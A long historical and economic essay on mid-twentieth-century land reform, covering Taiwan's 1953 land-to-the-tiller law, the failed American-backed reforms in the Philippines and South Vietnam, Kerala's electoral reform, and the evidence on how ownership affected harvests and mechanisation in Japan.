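In 1951 Prime Minister Chen Cheng published a radical plan for privately owned land. It would have divided farmland according to the number of people in each household, and limited how much land tenants could farm as well as how much landlords could keep. The government dropped this idea, probably in part because it had no reliable count of household members.

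Officials had to find out what each landlord owned across the island before they could enforce any limit on landholding. In 1951 and early 1952, staff at 59 land offices copied the records of every plot onto cards and sorted the cards by owner. They found few large estates. Landlords rented out 253,957 chia of private farmland, but individual owners held only 113,849 of it. Joint owners held 121,989, often because relatives had inherited a field and never divided it. A limit on individual holdings would therefore free little land, so the planners decided to take all jointly owned land that was rented out, however little each family had.

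Liao and Chu trace how the bill changed during 1952:

| Version | Paddy of medium quality that an individual landlord could keep | Jointly owned rented land | Area taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial government, summer 1952 | 2 chia, only if he lived locally | State takes all | 210,000 chia |
| Provincial assembly, August 1952 | 2 chia or slightly more, only if he lived locally | No compulsory purchase | at most 90,000 chia |
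| Cabinet, November 1952 | 3 chia, wherever he lived | State takes all | 180,000 chia |
| Law of January 1953 | 3 chia, wherever he lived | State takes nearly all | 143,568 chia |

The assembly had no power to amend the bill, but the government asked for its opinion. The assembly delayed by consulting the councils of Taiwan's counties and cities, and only Keelung's supported the bill without conditions. Some councils suggested waiting until the KMT had reconquered the mainland. The assembly then proposed changes that would have let landlords keep more than half of the land at risk, and asked for a price equal to three years' crops.

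Chiang Kai-shek insisted that the reform begin in January 1953. On 5 November 1952 Chen Cheng left his sickbed to settle the terms in cabinet. He decided to let every individual landlord, including those who lived elsewhere, keep three chia, which cut the number who would lose land from more than 20,000 to 7,750. When land officials asked him to reconsider, he replied that the policy was to give land to the tiller, not to bring down the landlords.

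Most members of the national legislature came from the mainland, and some worried that the law would one day apply to their own estates there. Chen Cheng assured them that each province could make its own rules after the reconquest. But he had already told the cabinet in 1951 that refugee landlords should not expect to recover land that the Communists had given away. He cited North Korea, where he said farmers wanted to know above all, when United Nations troops entered, whether the South would let them keep their new fields.

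The legislators received 97 petitions, mostly from landlords, and could not agree about the joint owners. Chiang Kai-shek settled the matter through the party. Joint owners who were old, orphaned or disabled and lived on their rent could keep land on the same terms as individuals. The state would ignore most transfers that families had made since April 1952, when many landlords began dividing their land among relatives. The law passed on 20 January 1953, after the legislature had extended its session twice.

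Landlords could keep up to three chia of medium paddy or six of dry land, and religious bodies and clan trusts could keep more. As in Japan and Korea, tenants bought the fields they already farmed. They could not resell the land for ten years unless they paid for it early. Nearly 33,000 officials and other staff completed the transfer by the end of 1953.

| | Area | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Rent cap, 1949 | 264,514 chia | 296,043 |
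| Public land sold by 1958 | about 71,700 chia | 139,688 |
| Private land transferred in 1953 | 143,568 chia | 194,823 |

Kim and Wang calculate that the two transfers covered 24 percent of Taiwan's farmland. The state took only 56 percent of the private land that landlords were renting out, partly because officials interpreted the exemptions generously. In Kaohsiung City, the exempt area within the city plan grew from 179 chia to 888, and one family's company owned 128 of them.

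The official claim that farmers owned 90 percent of their land after the reform is probably slightly too high. In 1952 owners cultivated 427,197 of the 681,154 chia of private farmland. Adding the land transferred in 1953 brings their share to 84 percent, and landlords' own sales to tenants that year would raise it by a few points. Kim and Wang find that 21.5 percent of farm households were still tenants after the reform, down from 36.3 percent.

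### Payment in crops and shares

In the spring of 1952 three Taiwanese officials visited Japan to study its reform. They learned that inflation had destroyed the value of the landlords' compensation, and that some tenants near the cities had resold their new fields for dozens of times the price they had paid. Taiwan therefore tied its land bonds to crops and exempted land inside areas that cities had already planned to develop. The exemption let landlords keep the future profits from building there.

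Landlords received 70 percent of the price in ten-year land bonds paying 4 percent interest. Bonds for paddy were denominated in rice, and bonds for dry land in sweet potatoes. The government redeemed most of the paddy bonds in rice, and the sweet potato bonds in cash at the current market price.

Landlords received the remaining 30 percent as shares in four state companies, which made cement and paper, processed farm and forest products, and ran mines and factories. The KMT had taken these businesses from the Japanese. Chen Cheng wanted the government to set a low value on the companies, because landlords would refuse the shares unless they were a bargain. Tenants still paid the full price of the land in crops or cash, so the government in effect exchanged former Japanese factories for grain.

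For the field that yields 100 sacks a year, the landlord received bonds for 175 sacks and shares worth 75. Interest added about a fifth to the bonds, so they paid him roughly 21 sacks a year for ten years. He had been collecting up to 37.5 sacks a year in rent under the cap, and as much as 57 before it.

The bonds were safer than the Japanese ones, and a special fund covered late payments by farmers. Taiwan Review's *Observations on the Payment of the Land Purchase Price* (1954) reports that Ladejinsky, the American adviser on Japan's reform, praised the bonds on a visit in July 1953 and regretted that Japan had not used something similar.

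But landlords were not confident that the government would pay. In May 1953 Chen Cheng heard that some were selling fields to their tenants for cash worth one and a half years' crops, instead of waiting for the official price of two and a half. In Korea, landlords who sold before the reform had often got more than the legal price. Taiwan's landlords probably accepted less because the rent cap had already made their land a poor investment and they wanted the money at once.

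### The American part

In 1948 the American Congress provided for a Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction to help farmers on the mainland. Three Chinese and two American commissioners ran it. Its chairman, Chiang Monlin, flew to Taiwan in March 1949 to offer Chen Cheng his help, and the commission moved there in August. The United States was then cutting off military aid to the KMT but kept funding the commission.

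The commission provided money and skilled staff for the reform. Its land division, under Tang Hui-sun, realised early on that the government would need to sort the land records by owner, and tested the method in two counties. Kim and Wang say that American aid paid for a large part of the whole programme.

There is much less evidence of American pressure. Liao and Chu know of no document that shows the United States intervening directly in the reform. Kim and Wang do give one example. American advisers, including Ladejinsky in an appeal to Chiang Kai-shek, urged the government to sell the sugar company's land, and in 1952 the government ordered the transfer. Ladejinsky had visited Taiwan's villages in 1949 and thought the average tenant's farmyard among the worst he had seen in Asia. He had less influence on the 1953 law. At the cabinet meeting in November 1952, the provincial governor, K.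 C. Wu, suggested consulting him. Chen Cheng agreed that somebody could write to Ladejinsky, then decided the main questions himself.

American influence sometimes helped the landlords too. In December 1949 Taiwanese politicians, many of them from landlord families, objected to two appointments to the provincial government, and the assembly suspended its session in protest. The KMT badly needed American support, and American officials were asking visitors from Taiwan whether the government was sharing power with local people and who might replace Chiang Kai-shek. On 5 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not help the KMT defend the island. Chiang complained in his diary that the Taiwanese were exploiting the crisis, but he gave in. The politicians used similar methods against the land bill two years later.

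The reform was mainly the KMT's own plan. The party had wanted something like it for decades, and the Communists' victory finally made it act. Even the commission's staff failed to persuade Chen Cheng to keep the stricter limit of two chia. American money and experts made the work faster and more thorough, and American pressure probably determined what happened to the sugar land.

### What the official account left out

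Many of the people who lost land in the reform were far from rich, although for decades the government presented it as a peaceful success that freed poor tenants from rich landlords. Kim and Wang report that nearly 100,000 of the 143,568 chia taken came from around 87,000 joint owners, an average of little more than one chia each. An individual landlord could keep three. Since the records sometimes counted a whole group of relatives as one owner, many of the real shares must have been even smaller.

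If four cousins had inherited two chia of paddy and rented it out, the state would normally have taken all of it, though one cousin could have kept it had he owned it alone. The government said that the shares were too small to matter and that some owners did not know where their fields were. It also had a practical reason, since the reform would have transferred very little land if joint owners had received the same allowance as individuals. Officials had considered recording each person's share on the cards but decided it was too much work.

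Individual landlords had friends in the assembly and the cabinet, and only 14 percent of them lost land. Joint owners had to rely mostly on petitions. In August 1953 a delegation from the legislature found that the treatment of joint owners was hurting the government politically. Officials then slightly relaxed the exemption for needy families.

Hsu (2007) argues in *Victims of KMT land reform still seek justice* that the KMT created a landlord class through the way it defined landlords. It classed 106,049 households as landlords, although most owned only a few thousand square metres. By a standard that the KMT government had used on the mainland in 1933, fewer than 3 percent of Taiwan's landowners would have counted as landlords. This is a strong objection to the official picture of rich exploiters. Hsu also writes that any small owner who rented out land lost it, but this was generally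 true only of joint owners. The article's estimate that the reform affected more than two million people, a quarter of the population, must include many who did not lose land.

Opposing the government was also dangerous. A June 1950 law made it a crime not to report a suspected communist and let the security forces search and arrest suspects. Military courts then tried them. Several historians have therefore described the landlords as too frightened to resist after the killings of 1947 and years of forced rice sales to the state. This account became influential during Taiwan's democracy movement, which saw the reform as another way an outside regime had subdued the Taiwanese.

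Liao and Chu reject this account and argue that the landlords had real power and used it to win large concessions. They have their own political purpose, which is to make Taiwanese see the reform as progressive, but the cabinet minutes and petitions support them for 1952. Those records also count against the claim by Chiang and colleagues that the KMT met little domestic resistance. For 1949 the older account is closer to the truth, and Liao and Chu themselves describe landlords who had no time to organise. Men with seats in an assembly could still bargain over the terms under martial law, but everyone else had good reason to keep quiet.

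The tenants had little say either. Their committees asked the legislature to make no more concessions to landlords, but Liao and Chu find no sign that they influenced the cabinet. Most hired farm workers received nothing, because the law gave land to whoever was already renting it.

### The rent law today

The legislature repealed the 1953 law in 1993, but the 1951 rent law is still in force and protects families whose leases the government registered under it. Their rent cannot exceed 37.5 percent of the standard yield, and a landlord cannot take the land back at the end of a six-year term if the tenant's family would lose its livelihood. If the government rezones the field for building, the landlord can end the lease but must pay the tenant a third of the land's official value after tax. In 2004 the constitutional court upheld most of these rules.

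Since 2000, landlords and tenants have been able to set their own terms in new farm leases, so the old leases are slowly disappearing. Most of those that remain come up for renewal together when their current term ends on 31 December 2026.

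## The Philippines and South Vietnam: where American pressure failed, and why

Robert Hardie and Wolf Ladejinsky, two Americans who had worked on Japan's land reform, later tried to repeat it, Hardie in the Philippines and Ladejinsky in South Vietnam. Both countries relied on American aid and faced communist rebels who were promising land to tenants. But neither government transferred much land in the 1950s, and South Vietnam passed a strong law only in 1970, five years before the state collapsed.

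### The Philippines before the Hardie report

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and ran its government until 1935, so it had much the same power there as it later had in Japan. It used little of that power to redistribute land. In the early 1900s it bought estates from Catholic religious orders, which had been in conflict with their tenants for about two hundred years, and resold them to small owners. According to Fisher (2012), an American government study written in about 1961 and released much later, the purchase covered 155,000 hectares and had a limited effect. Meanwhile, landowning families took the lead in national politics. Tenancy rates doubled after 1903, reaching nearly 50 percent nationally and 88 percent in Pampanga, a rice province north of Manila. Most tenants kept only about half their crop.

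The rice provinces were the base of the Hukbalahap, or Huks, a communist-led peasant army that had fought the Japanese during the war. The Huks seized the estates of landlords who had fled, and after 1945 they stopped the owners from coming back. By early 1950 they were raiding towns near Manila.

That July an American economic mission under Daniel Bell, a former Treasury official, arrived at the invitation of President Elpidio Quirino. It recommended $250 million in aid over five years, on condition that the Philippines carry out reforms. According to Fisher, the United States had never before explicitly tied aid to social reform. The Americans held back the first instalment until the Philippine Congress, which landlords dominated, had raised taxes and passed a minimum wage that covered farm workers.

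So American pressure could move the landlords when money depended on a specific law. Bell's mission also wanted the government to buy large estates and resell them to the people who farmed them, but the Americans left this for later. *The Development of Post-War Philippine Land Reform* (Wurfel 1983) points out that American aid backed the mission's less threatening proposals, such as farm credit and land titles, but not redistribution. In the year of the mission, Quirino's government abolished the agency that had been buying estates and bought no more for the rest of his term, although the rebellion was then at its height.

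### A Japanese plan without MacArthur

Hardie had taken part in the Japanese reform before he joined the American aid mission in Manila. In *Philippine land tenure reform analysis and recommendations* (Hardie 1952), he proposed a very similar reform for the Philippines. The government would buy all land belonging to absentee landlords, and everything above four hectares that a resident landlord rented out. It would set prices well below the market price, using a formula based on what the land produced, and resell the land to the farmers. A powerful new authority under the president would run the programme. Admiral Raymond Spruance, the American ambassador, was known to support it.

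The report also warned that rural conditions might get so bad that the United States would have to take "direct, expensive, and arbitrary steps" to keep the country from falling to the communists. Filipino politicians read this as a threat to intervene, six years after independence. The speaker of the House called the report "Communist-inspired", and Quirino complained to American officials that it was an affront to Philippine sovereignty. He later reportedly admitted that the proposals bothered him less than the ammunition they gave the opposition. In 1953 the House committee on "Un-Filipino Activities" published its own analysis, *Preliminary study and analysis of the M.S.A., Hardie report* (Tizon 1953).

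Fisher blames the report's failure on its arrogant wording. The wording made the report easier to attack, but the main problem was probably that nobody in Manila could overrule Congress the way MacArthur had overruled the Diet in Japan. Two years later, Filipino officials drafted their own land bill without the offensive wording, and the same Congress gutted that too.

The Americans soon gave up. In 1953 the mission's chief left, a new adviser replaced Hardie, and the mission declared in another report that land reform was "not a necessary part" of agrarian reform. Wurfel writes that the mission never supported Hardie's plan, while Fisher says that it held a strong position and then abandoned it. Fisher's version seems more likely, because the mission had published the plan. By the end of 1952, the defence secretary, Ramon Magsaysay, had rebuilt the army with American training and equipment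 and broken the rebellion. Fisher notes that landlords also became less willing to make concessions as their fear subsided.

### Magsaysay's two laws

Magsaysay won the presidency in 1953 by campaigning in the villages. *Philippine Agrarian Reform under Magsaysay* (Wurfel, 1958) traces his two main bills through Congress.

The Agricultural Tenancy Act of 1954 regulated the terms of tenancy but left ownership alone. It gave tenants some protection, since a landlord could now evict them only for reasons listed in the law and with a court's permission. Congress provided no money to enforce the act, so Magsaysay paid for an enforcement commission from his contingency fund. Congress then took another year to create a tenancy court and voted it funds for a financial year that had 17 days left. In its first full year of operation, the court received 2,589 new cases, slightly more than its predecessor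 had received in the previous three years.

Congress weakened the bill far more on ownership. The draft of May 1954 let the state buy estates of any size and pay at least half the price of any negotiated purchase in certificates redeemed over 25 years. In the final Land Reform Act of September 1955, payment was effectively in cash. The Senate had wanted to let an owner keep 150 hectares and the House 1,024. They settled on 300 hectares for a person and 600 for a company, and counted only contiguous land toward these limits.

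One congressman proposed renaming the land reform bill "An act defining a landlord tenure policy". Suppose a landlord owned a single block of 400 hectares, divided among about 180 tenants with average-sized farms. He could have kept four hectares under Hardie's plan and about one in Japan, but the Act let him keep 300. Only about 45 of the tenants could therefore become owners, yet a majority of all 180 had to sign the petition that started the process. He could also avoid a forced sale entirely by selling a narrow strip through the middle of the estate before the tenants petitioned. He would then own two blocks of about 200 hectares, and the state could not force him to sell either. Some landlords instead registered land in the names of relatives.

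Owners who did want to sell found the Act useful. Wurfel examined 33 of the estates that officials had investigated and found that the owners of 19 had started the process, often for land that was barren, idle or in dispute. When an unwilling owner went to court, the judges could set a high price. In one case they set it at 4,000 pesos a hectare, nearly twice the usual price of good riceland. Tenants had to repay whatever the state paid.

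By the end of June 1956 the new land agency had received 251 petitions from tenants and had bought one estate, with 187 tenants on it. Purchases then rose to 18 estates in the 1958 financial year but fell again after Magsaysay died and his allies left the government. Wurfel calculates that, at the average pace of the Magsaysay government and its successor, the state would have needed about 700 years to transfer the country's 1.8 million hectares of rented land.

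Later presidents met the same obstacle. A 1963 law cut the amount of land an owner could keep to 75 hectares but exempted sugar and coconut land, and by 1966 the state had bought no farms under it. In the late 1980s President Corazon Aquino left a new Congress to set the limits on holdings, and most of its members had ties to landed interests, according to Country Studies' *Land Tenancy and Land Reform*.

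### South Vietnam and the hundred-hectare limit

In 1954 the US Department of Agriculture fired Ladejinsky as a security risk because of his Soviet origins, as the Foreign Service Journal recounts. Another American agency almost immediately hired him to direct its land reform work in South Vietnam, where Ngo Dinh Diem had just come to power. He stayed until 1961, but he could only advise the government in Saigon, whereas in Tokyo he had worked for an occupying army that gave the government orders.

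Kapstein's *Foreign Aid and Counterinsurgency Policy* (2013) draws on Ladejinsky's reports from 1955. Tenants farmed an estimated 90 percent or more of the land in the main rice-growing regions, including the Mekong Delta, according to surveys. A tenant might pay 35 percent of the crop, plus a fee worth about 15 days' wages.

The communist-led Viet Minh had already handed out land in much of the countryside during their war against the French, so many tenants had stopped paying rent and some regarded their fields as their own. Diem's government recognised the landlords' titles and capped rent at 25 percent of the crop. This was a good offer to tenants who had been paying more, but those the Viet Minh had freed from rent would have to start paying again.

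Diem's land law of 1956 let each landlord keep 100 hectares, more than thirty times the limit in Taiwan. The state bought the rest and sold it to tenants, who had six years to pay. By 1961, when the programme effectively stopped, 121,123 buyers had received about 300,000 hectares, an average of about 2.5 hectares each, which made a decent farm. But South Vietnam had some 5.7 million farm workers, most of them tenants, so the great majority received nothing. The government also enforced the rent cap inconsistently. In some areas landlords collected more through private arrangements, and in others the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas who succeeded the Viet Minh, forced rents below the legal limit.

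Kapstein quotes an American field researcher, Bredo, who wrote in 1970 that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had given land reform no money or advisers. American officials disagreed about how much it mattered. Opponents feared that Diem and his successors would fall without the support of landlords, senior officials and army officers, many of whom came from landed families. The Americans instead promoted fertiliser and new varieties of rice, which would raise farm incomes without taking anything from the landlords. When government troops recaptured a village, the landlord or his agent sometimes came back with them to collect rent.

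### Land to the Tiller, 1970

In March 1970 President Nguyen Van Thieu launched a much more radical programme, Land to the Tiller. Tenants received, free of charge, the fields they worked, and the state paid the landlords, largely with American money. Landlords who did not farm could keep none of the land they rented out. According to a CIA paper, tenants worked about 60 percent of the land under rice and secondary crops before the law, and the changes that followed were radical. The government set out to transfer about a million hectares, roughly three times what Diem had transferred, and had more or less done so by 1973.

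Rulers with close ties to landlords had thus passed a law about as severe as Japan's. They could probably do so because the landlords had little left to lose: many had fled to the cities years earlier and could not collect rent in areas that the Viet Cong controlled, so payment for the land was better than nothing. The payments also cost Saigon little, since American taxpayers covered much of the bill.

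American troops were already leaving, and in 1975 the North Vietnamese army conquered the South. Kapstein thinks the reform came too late. Its effect on the war is hard to judge from the outcome, because the North won with regular troops and tanks, and could have done so even if every new owner had been loyal to Saigon. The reform also had only five years to take effect, compared with decades for Japan's small owners.

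### Six explanations and five countries

*The greatest good for the greatest number*, a dissertation on American land redistribution in Asia from 1945 to 1969, observes that American reformers used much the same method everywhere. Hardie and Ladejinsky each worked in one country where reform succeeded and another where it failed. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from the countries themselves, or from how much power the Americans had there. The table lists six conditions that might explain it.

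| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Philippines | South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of government | Yes, until 1952 | Until 1948, before the main law | No | No, after 1946 | No |
| Rulers' ties to landlords | None in SCAP, strong in the Diet | Mixed: a strong landlord party without a majority | Few | Strong | Strong |
| Communist rival offering land | Weak | North Korea | Mainland China | Huks, until about 1953 | Viet Minh, then Viet Cong |
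| Usable land records | Yes | Yes, with a new survey | Yes, after officials sorted them by owner | Poor | Incomplete |
| Organised tenants | Yes | Some | Few | Some | Mostly under communist leadership |
| Cheap compensation | Yes, after inflation | Yes, 1.5 years' crop | Fairly, 2.5 years' crop in bonds and shares | No, cash at market price or above | 1970: yes for Saigon, because America paid |
| Land transferred | 1.7 to 1.9 million hectares | About 577,000 hectares | About 215,000 hectares | Under 3,000 hectares a year | 300,000 hectares by 1961, about 1 million more after 1970 |

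Foreign control was decisive in Japan, but Taiwan carried out land reform without it, and South Korea passed its main law after the American military government had ended. Control was not enough by itself either, since tenancy grew in the Philippines during the 37 years that the Americans governed it directly.

The communist threat, a popular explanation for land reform, fits these cases badly. Both failures happened in countries where communists were fighting the government and giving land away, while Japan, which had the weakest communist movement of the five, carried out the most thorough reform. *Land Reform*, a study of Philippine policy under Ferdinand Marcos and Aquino, notes that the Huks' growing strength did not persuade Quirino to act, and suggests that elites are often too quick to believe a threat is weak or over. Ladejinsky wrote in *Agrarian Reform in Asia* (1964) that other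 governments looked harder at their land problems because of communism, but that land reform itself goes back at least to ancient Rome.

A threat probably pushes a government towards reform only if the government has no easier way to deal with it. Filipino landlords could rely on an army that the Americans trained and equipped. Kapstein argues that foreign military power can reduce an elite's reasons to make concessions, and the Philippine case fits this well because the landlords kept their land after the army beat the Huk rebels.

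Administrative problems, including bad land records, slowed reform, but politics seems to have mattered more. In Manila, the fighting of 1945 had destroyed the government's files on large estates or left them in chaos. Rethink Priorities, a research group that studied whether charities should promote land redistribution, suggests that southeast Asian governments may have lacked capable officials more than political will. But Philippine officials worked quickly when no powerful landlord stood in their way. With $735,000 of American aid for office machines and other improvements, the land bureau raised the number of titles it issued for public land nearly sixfold in about three years. South Vietnam also transferred a million hectares during a war.

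Organised tenants helped in Japan, where they filled seats on the land committees. The World Bank's *Land Reform* (1975) counts pressure from organised beneficiaries among the main conditions for success. Taiwan is an exception, since its tenants had almost no say in the law. The Philippines had a national farmers' federation with more than 50,000 members and a steady flow of petitions, but these could not overcome a retention limit that let landlords keep up to 300 hectares.

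Low compensation for landlords closely tracks the success of reform, but it is hardly a separate cause, because the same politicians decided how much land to take and what to pay for it. Magsaysay's draft would have paid landlords slowly, in certificates, but Congress removed that provision along with everything else the landlords disliked.

The remaining explanation is the rulers' ties to landlords, which Chiang and colleagues favour. They contrast the KMT with governments in the Philippines, South Vietnam and India that had close ties to landlords. This explanation fits the table best, since neither SCAP nor the KMT depended on landlords. South Korea fits less neatly, because landlords had a powerful party there, though other members of the Assembly outvoted it. South Vietnam in 1970 fits only if the landlords had already lost control of the countryside.

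Five cases cannot settle the matter. Historians picked them because they already knew how the reforms had turned out, and it is easy to describe a government as close to the landlords once it has failed to take their land. The table also has more explanations than countries. If each of the six conditions were a coin toss in each country, the chance that at least one matched all five outcomes would be about one in six.

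### Autocrats and vulnerable governments

Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by studying more countries. Michael Albertus, in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), uses records of land reform in Latin America since 1930 and in a wider set of countries elsewhere. He argues that large redistributions need a split between rulers and landowners, and few institutions that can block the rulers. Both conditions are more common in autocracies. A dictator who owes nothing to landlords can destroy a rival group and win over the rural poor at the same time. An elected president must get a bill through a legislature and then defend it in court, which gives landlords several chances to stop it.

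Taiwan fits this theory almost exactly, as does Japan if MacArthur counts as an autocrat. The Philippine Congress of 1955 fits too, as does Diem, an autocrat who depended on landlords and took little from them. Marcos tested the theory further when he closed Congress and declared martial law in 1972. Weeks later he decreed that tenants on rice and corn land should become owners and that landlords could keep only seven hectares. No elected Philippine president had gone that far. But the decree left out sugar and coconut land, and officials carried it out slowly, so removing the legislature was not enough to produce a reform like Taiwan's.

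*The Political Consequences of Land Reform in Southeast Asia* argues that land reform seems to have weakened the governments behind it in South Vietnam and the Philippines, contrary to the common view that a strong leader can use it to bring stability. Wurfel's account of the 1950s suggests that this happened partly because each new law raised tenants' hopes, then left them angrier than before when little land followed.

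Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater developed a different theory in 2005 to explain why South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore built such effective states. They argue that leaders there faced three pressures at once: unrest at home that could have brought them down, threats from foreign enemies, and the lack of an easy source of money such as oil. They call this combination "systemic vulnerability". It forced leaders to keep ordinary people content and to build an efficient economy to pay for it. Leaders in the Philippines had more natural resources and no hostile neighbour, so they could stay in power by buying off a small elite.

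This helps explain why the Huks did not have the same effect as Mao's army across the Taiwan Strait. The theory is less convincing on money. American aid may have let South Vietnam's rulers put off reform even though they faced as much danger as any country in the region, but Taiwan and South Korea also received a great deal of aid. The KMT capped rents while it was losing American military aid, but took the landlords' land only after that aid had resumed. Doner and his colleagues were also mainly explaining economic institutions, of which land reform was only a small part.

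### Kerala: land reform by election

Elected governments have also taken land from strong landlord classes, so reform does not always require an outside power or a dictator. South Korea's Assembly is a partial example, because it acted after American officials had sold the former Japanese land and with a communist state across the border. Kerala, a state in southern India, is a clearer one.

Kerala's voters elected a communist government in 1957 on a programme that included land reform, but India's central government dismissed it two years later, before it had finished the reform. According to *Land to the Landless*, an online essay on the history of land reform, the communists returned to power and passed a law in 1969 that abolished tenancy and limited the size of holdings. Landlords had full political rights and used the courts to delay the law, but tenants and farm labourers were organised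 well enough to keep up the pressure through several elections. Most of those who gained were tenants. The limit on holdings, which exempted plantations, provided much less land for labourers.

In 1972 India's parliament amended the constitution to protect Kerala's land reform law from most challenges in court. The head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala had already sued over the monastery's land, and in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in his case that parliament could not change the constitution's basic structure. The court still upheld the amendment that protected the reform.

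Kerala shows that land reform doesn't require an outside power to impose it. The central government in Delhi, the outside power in this case, had even removed the reformers from office. But reform through elections took much longer than reform in Japan, which the occupation completed in about four years. In Kerala, twelve years passed between the first election victory and the decisive law, and carrying out the law took several more. Success through elections is also unusual. Chiang and colleagues describe India's land reforms overall as only partly implemented, even though every state had elections. *State Society Relations in Land Reform Implementation in the Philippines* (2001) concludes that radical reform generally requires radical groups to take power, usually by revolution or military coup and only sometimes by election.

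### How often it can happen

Aid advisers have mostly given up on repeating the East Asian reforms. By 1975 the World Bank had concluded that many countries had passed land reform laws but few had carried them out. Those few had done so only after a change of government in circumstances that favoured drastic change. Its examples included Japan, Taiwan, Mexico and Kenya.

Rethink Priorities was even more pessimistic almost fifty years later. It thinks a well-run redistribution could greatly help a poor country, but that campaigning for one would be a bad use of money, because success has usually followed war, revolution or independence. It found no large, reputable charity that campaigns for radical redistribution. It also quotes a 2020 report by the International Land Coalition, an alliance of land-rights organisations, which says such reforms need "exceptional social and political conditions".

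These analysts were asking what a charity or an aid agency could achieve by persuasion, the approach that failed in Manila. Their pessimism applies less to a power that can overrule a legislature, as MacArthur did. Reformers without that power face a problem that the economist Dietrich Vollrath described to Rethink Priorities: large landowners have the most power to stop redistribution in the countries where it might help most, such as those of Latin America.

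## What the reforms did to harvests, jobs and schooling

Landlords who block a land reform hold their country back only if the reform would have made it richer. The best-known argument that it would is in Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works* (2013), a popular history that treats land reform as the first step in the rise of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and later China. A poor country has little capital but many people, most of them farmers. Studwell argues that if each family has its own small plot, it will tend the land almost like a garden, working extra hours even when each adds very little, and the harvest per hectare will rise about as high as it can go.

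Studwell says that besides giving farmers ownership of land, governments had to provide credit, training and help with selling crops. His later book, *How Africa Works*, recommends much the same combination for Africa, with land redistribution and credit for seeds and fertiliser, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

Harvests rose after the reforms. In Taiwan, rice yields grew by more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961. But much else changed in those years, and economists have only recently collected the local records needed to find out how much of the growth came from the change in ownership.

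### Crop shares and fixed rents

The usual explanation of why owners should grow more than tenants goes back to the English economist Alfred Marshall. Write *e* for the farmer's effort, *f(e)* for the harvest and *c(e)* for what the effort costs him, all measured in rice. An owner keeps the whole harvest, so he works until the extra rice from a little more effort just equals its cost, *f′(e) = c′(e)*. A tenant who keeps only a share *s* of the crop still bears the whole cost, so he stops when

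*s × f′(e) = c′(e)*

Each extra hour in the field adds less rice than the one before, and a tenant who owes the landlord a share of the crop keeps only part of that rice. The tenant therefore stops working sooner than an owner would. Economists call the lost output "Marshallian inefficiency".

Kim and Lee use a simple case to show how giving up part of the crop reduces a tenant's incentive to work. They assume that the harvest grows with the square root of effort and that the cost of effort grows with the square of effort. A tenant who keeps half the crop then works 37 percent less than an equally skilled owner of the same land and harvests 21 percent less. A tenant who keeps 80 percent harvests 7 percent less than the owner.

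The loss comes from sharing the crop, and a fixed rent removes it. Suppose a farmer can weed a field up to five times. The first weeding adds 100 kilograms of rice to the harvest, the second 80, and the next three 60, 40 and 20. Each weeding takes effort that the farmer values at 35 kilograms. An owner weeds four times, because a fifth weeding would add less rice than he thinks the effort is worth. A tenant who keeps half the crop would get only 30 kilograms from the third weeding, so he stops after two. Now suppose the landlord charges a flat 90 kilograms, the same amount he collected as his half. The tenant keeps everything above that, so the third and fourth weedings become worth doing.

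| | Weedings | Harvest | Rent | Left for the farmer after rent and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 4 | 280 kg | none | 140 kg |
| Tenant who keeps half the crop | 2 | 180 kg | 90 kg | 20 kg |
| Tenant with a fixed rent | 4 | 280 kg | 90 kg | 50 kg |

A farmer who owns his land is far better off than a tenant who pays a fixed rent, but both grow the same amount of rice. Where rents are already fixed, giving tenants the land should therefore make them richer without raising the harvest.

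Korean landlords usually took half the paddy crop, whereas Japanese and Taiwanese landlords charged a fixed amount. Kim and Wang cite a 1984 article by Richard Barrett which shows that economists who described Taiwan's tenants as sharecroppers had misread the rental agreements. They also cite research which found that Taiwan's 1949 rent cap had little effect on productivity up to 1951. The theory predicts this, because the cap only lowered a fixed payment.

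The incentive argument therefore predicts higher yields in Korea and little change in Japan or Taiwan. But fixed rents can still weaken a tenant's incentives. Japanese landlords reduced the rent after a poor harvest, so some of the incentive problem returned in bad years. A landlord who raised the rent whenever yields improved would also in effect be taking a share of the harvest. And a tenant on a fixed rent has no reason to plant trees or drain a field if the landlord can evict him before the work pays off. Ownership might still have raised output by removing these problems, though probably more slowly.

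### Machines and migrants in Japan

The evidence on Japanese harvests agrees with the theory. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, concludes that the reform had little effect on production. Small tenants became small owners, and farming went on much as it had before the war. Output did grow, possibly because farmers had learned better techniques and could again get fertiliser, which had been scarce during the war. Kawagoe is cautious about the causes and calls for more empirical work.

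In *The Fable of Land Reform*, the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer goes further and argues that the reform slowed productivity growth. Leases had been a form of credit for farmers without savings, but the reform and later laws ended this. Good farmers now had to buy land outright, and people with money had less reason to invest in farming. Ramseyer finds that productivity grew most slowly where the reform had transferred the most land.

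The argument about credit is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The areas with the largest land transfers also had the most tenancy before the war, so they may have grown slowly for reasons that predate the reform. Even if the reform did slow their growth, the cause could have been the later restrictions on leasing rather than the transfer itself.

Kitamura (2018), in *Land Ownership and Development*, objects that both studies cover only the 1940s and 1950s, before cheap farm machines arrived. Japanese farmers then still tilled the soil by hand or with animals. The power tiller, a small two-wheeled tractor that the farmer walks behind, changed this. An American model reached Japan in 1952, and Japanese manufacturers adapted the idea to local soils. In 1959 Honda brought out a tiller for 100,000 yen, while its rivals charged 150,000 or more. The average farm household earned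 187,000 yen from farming in 1960. One family with three hectares in Yamagata prefecture needed four workers before it bought a tiller and only two afterwards.

*Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura 2022) uses records from about 2,800 municipalities to test whether owners bought these machines sooner than tenants did. After the reform, owners farmed 89 percent of the land in the average municipality, but more tenants remained in some places than in others. Kitamura compares the change after 1959 in places with many owners to the change in places with fewer. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as better soil, but it assumes that without the cheap machines both would have changed in the same way. The two groups looked much alike in 1950 and 1955, which supports the assumption.

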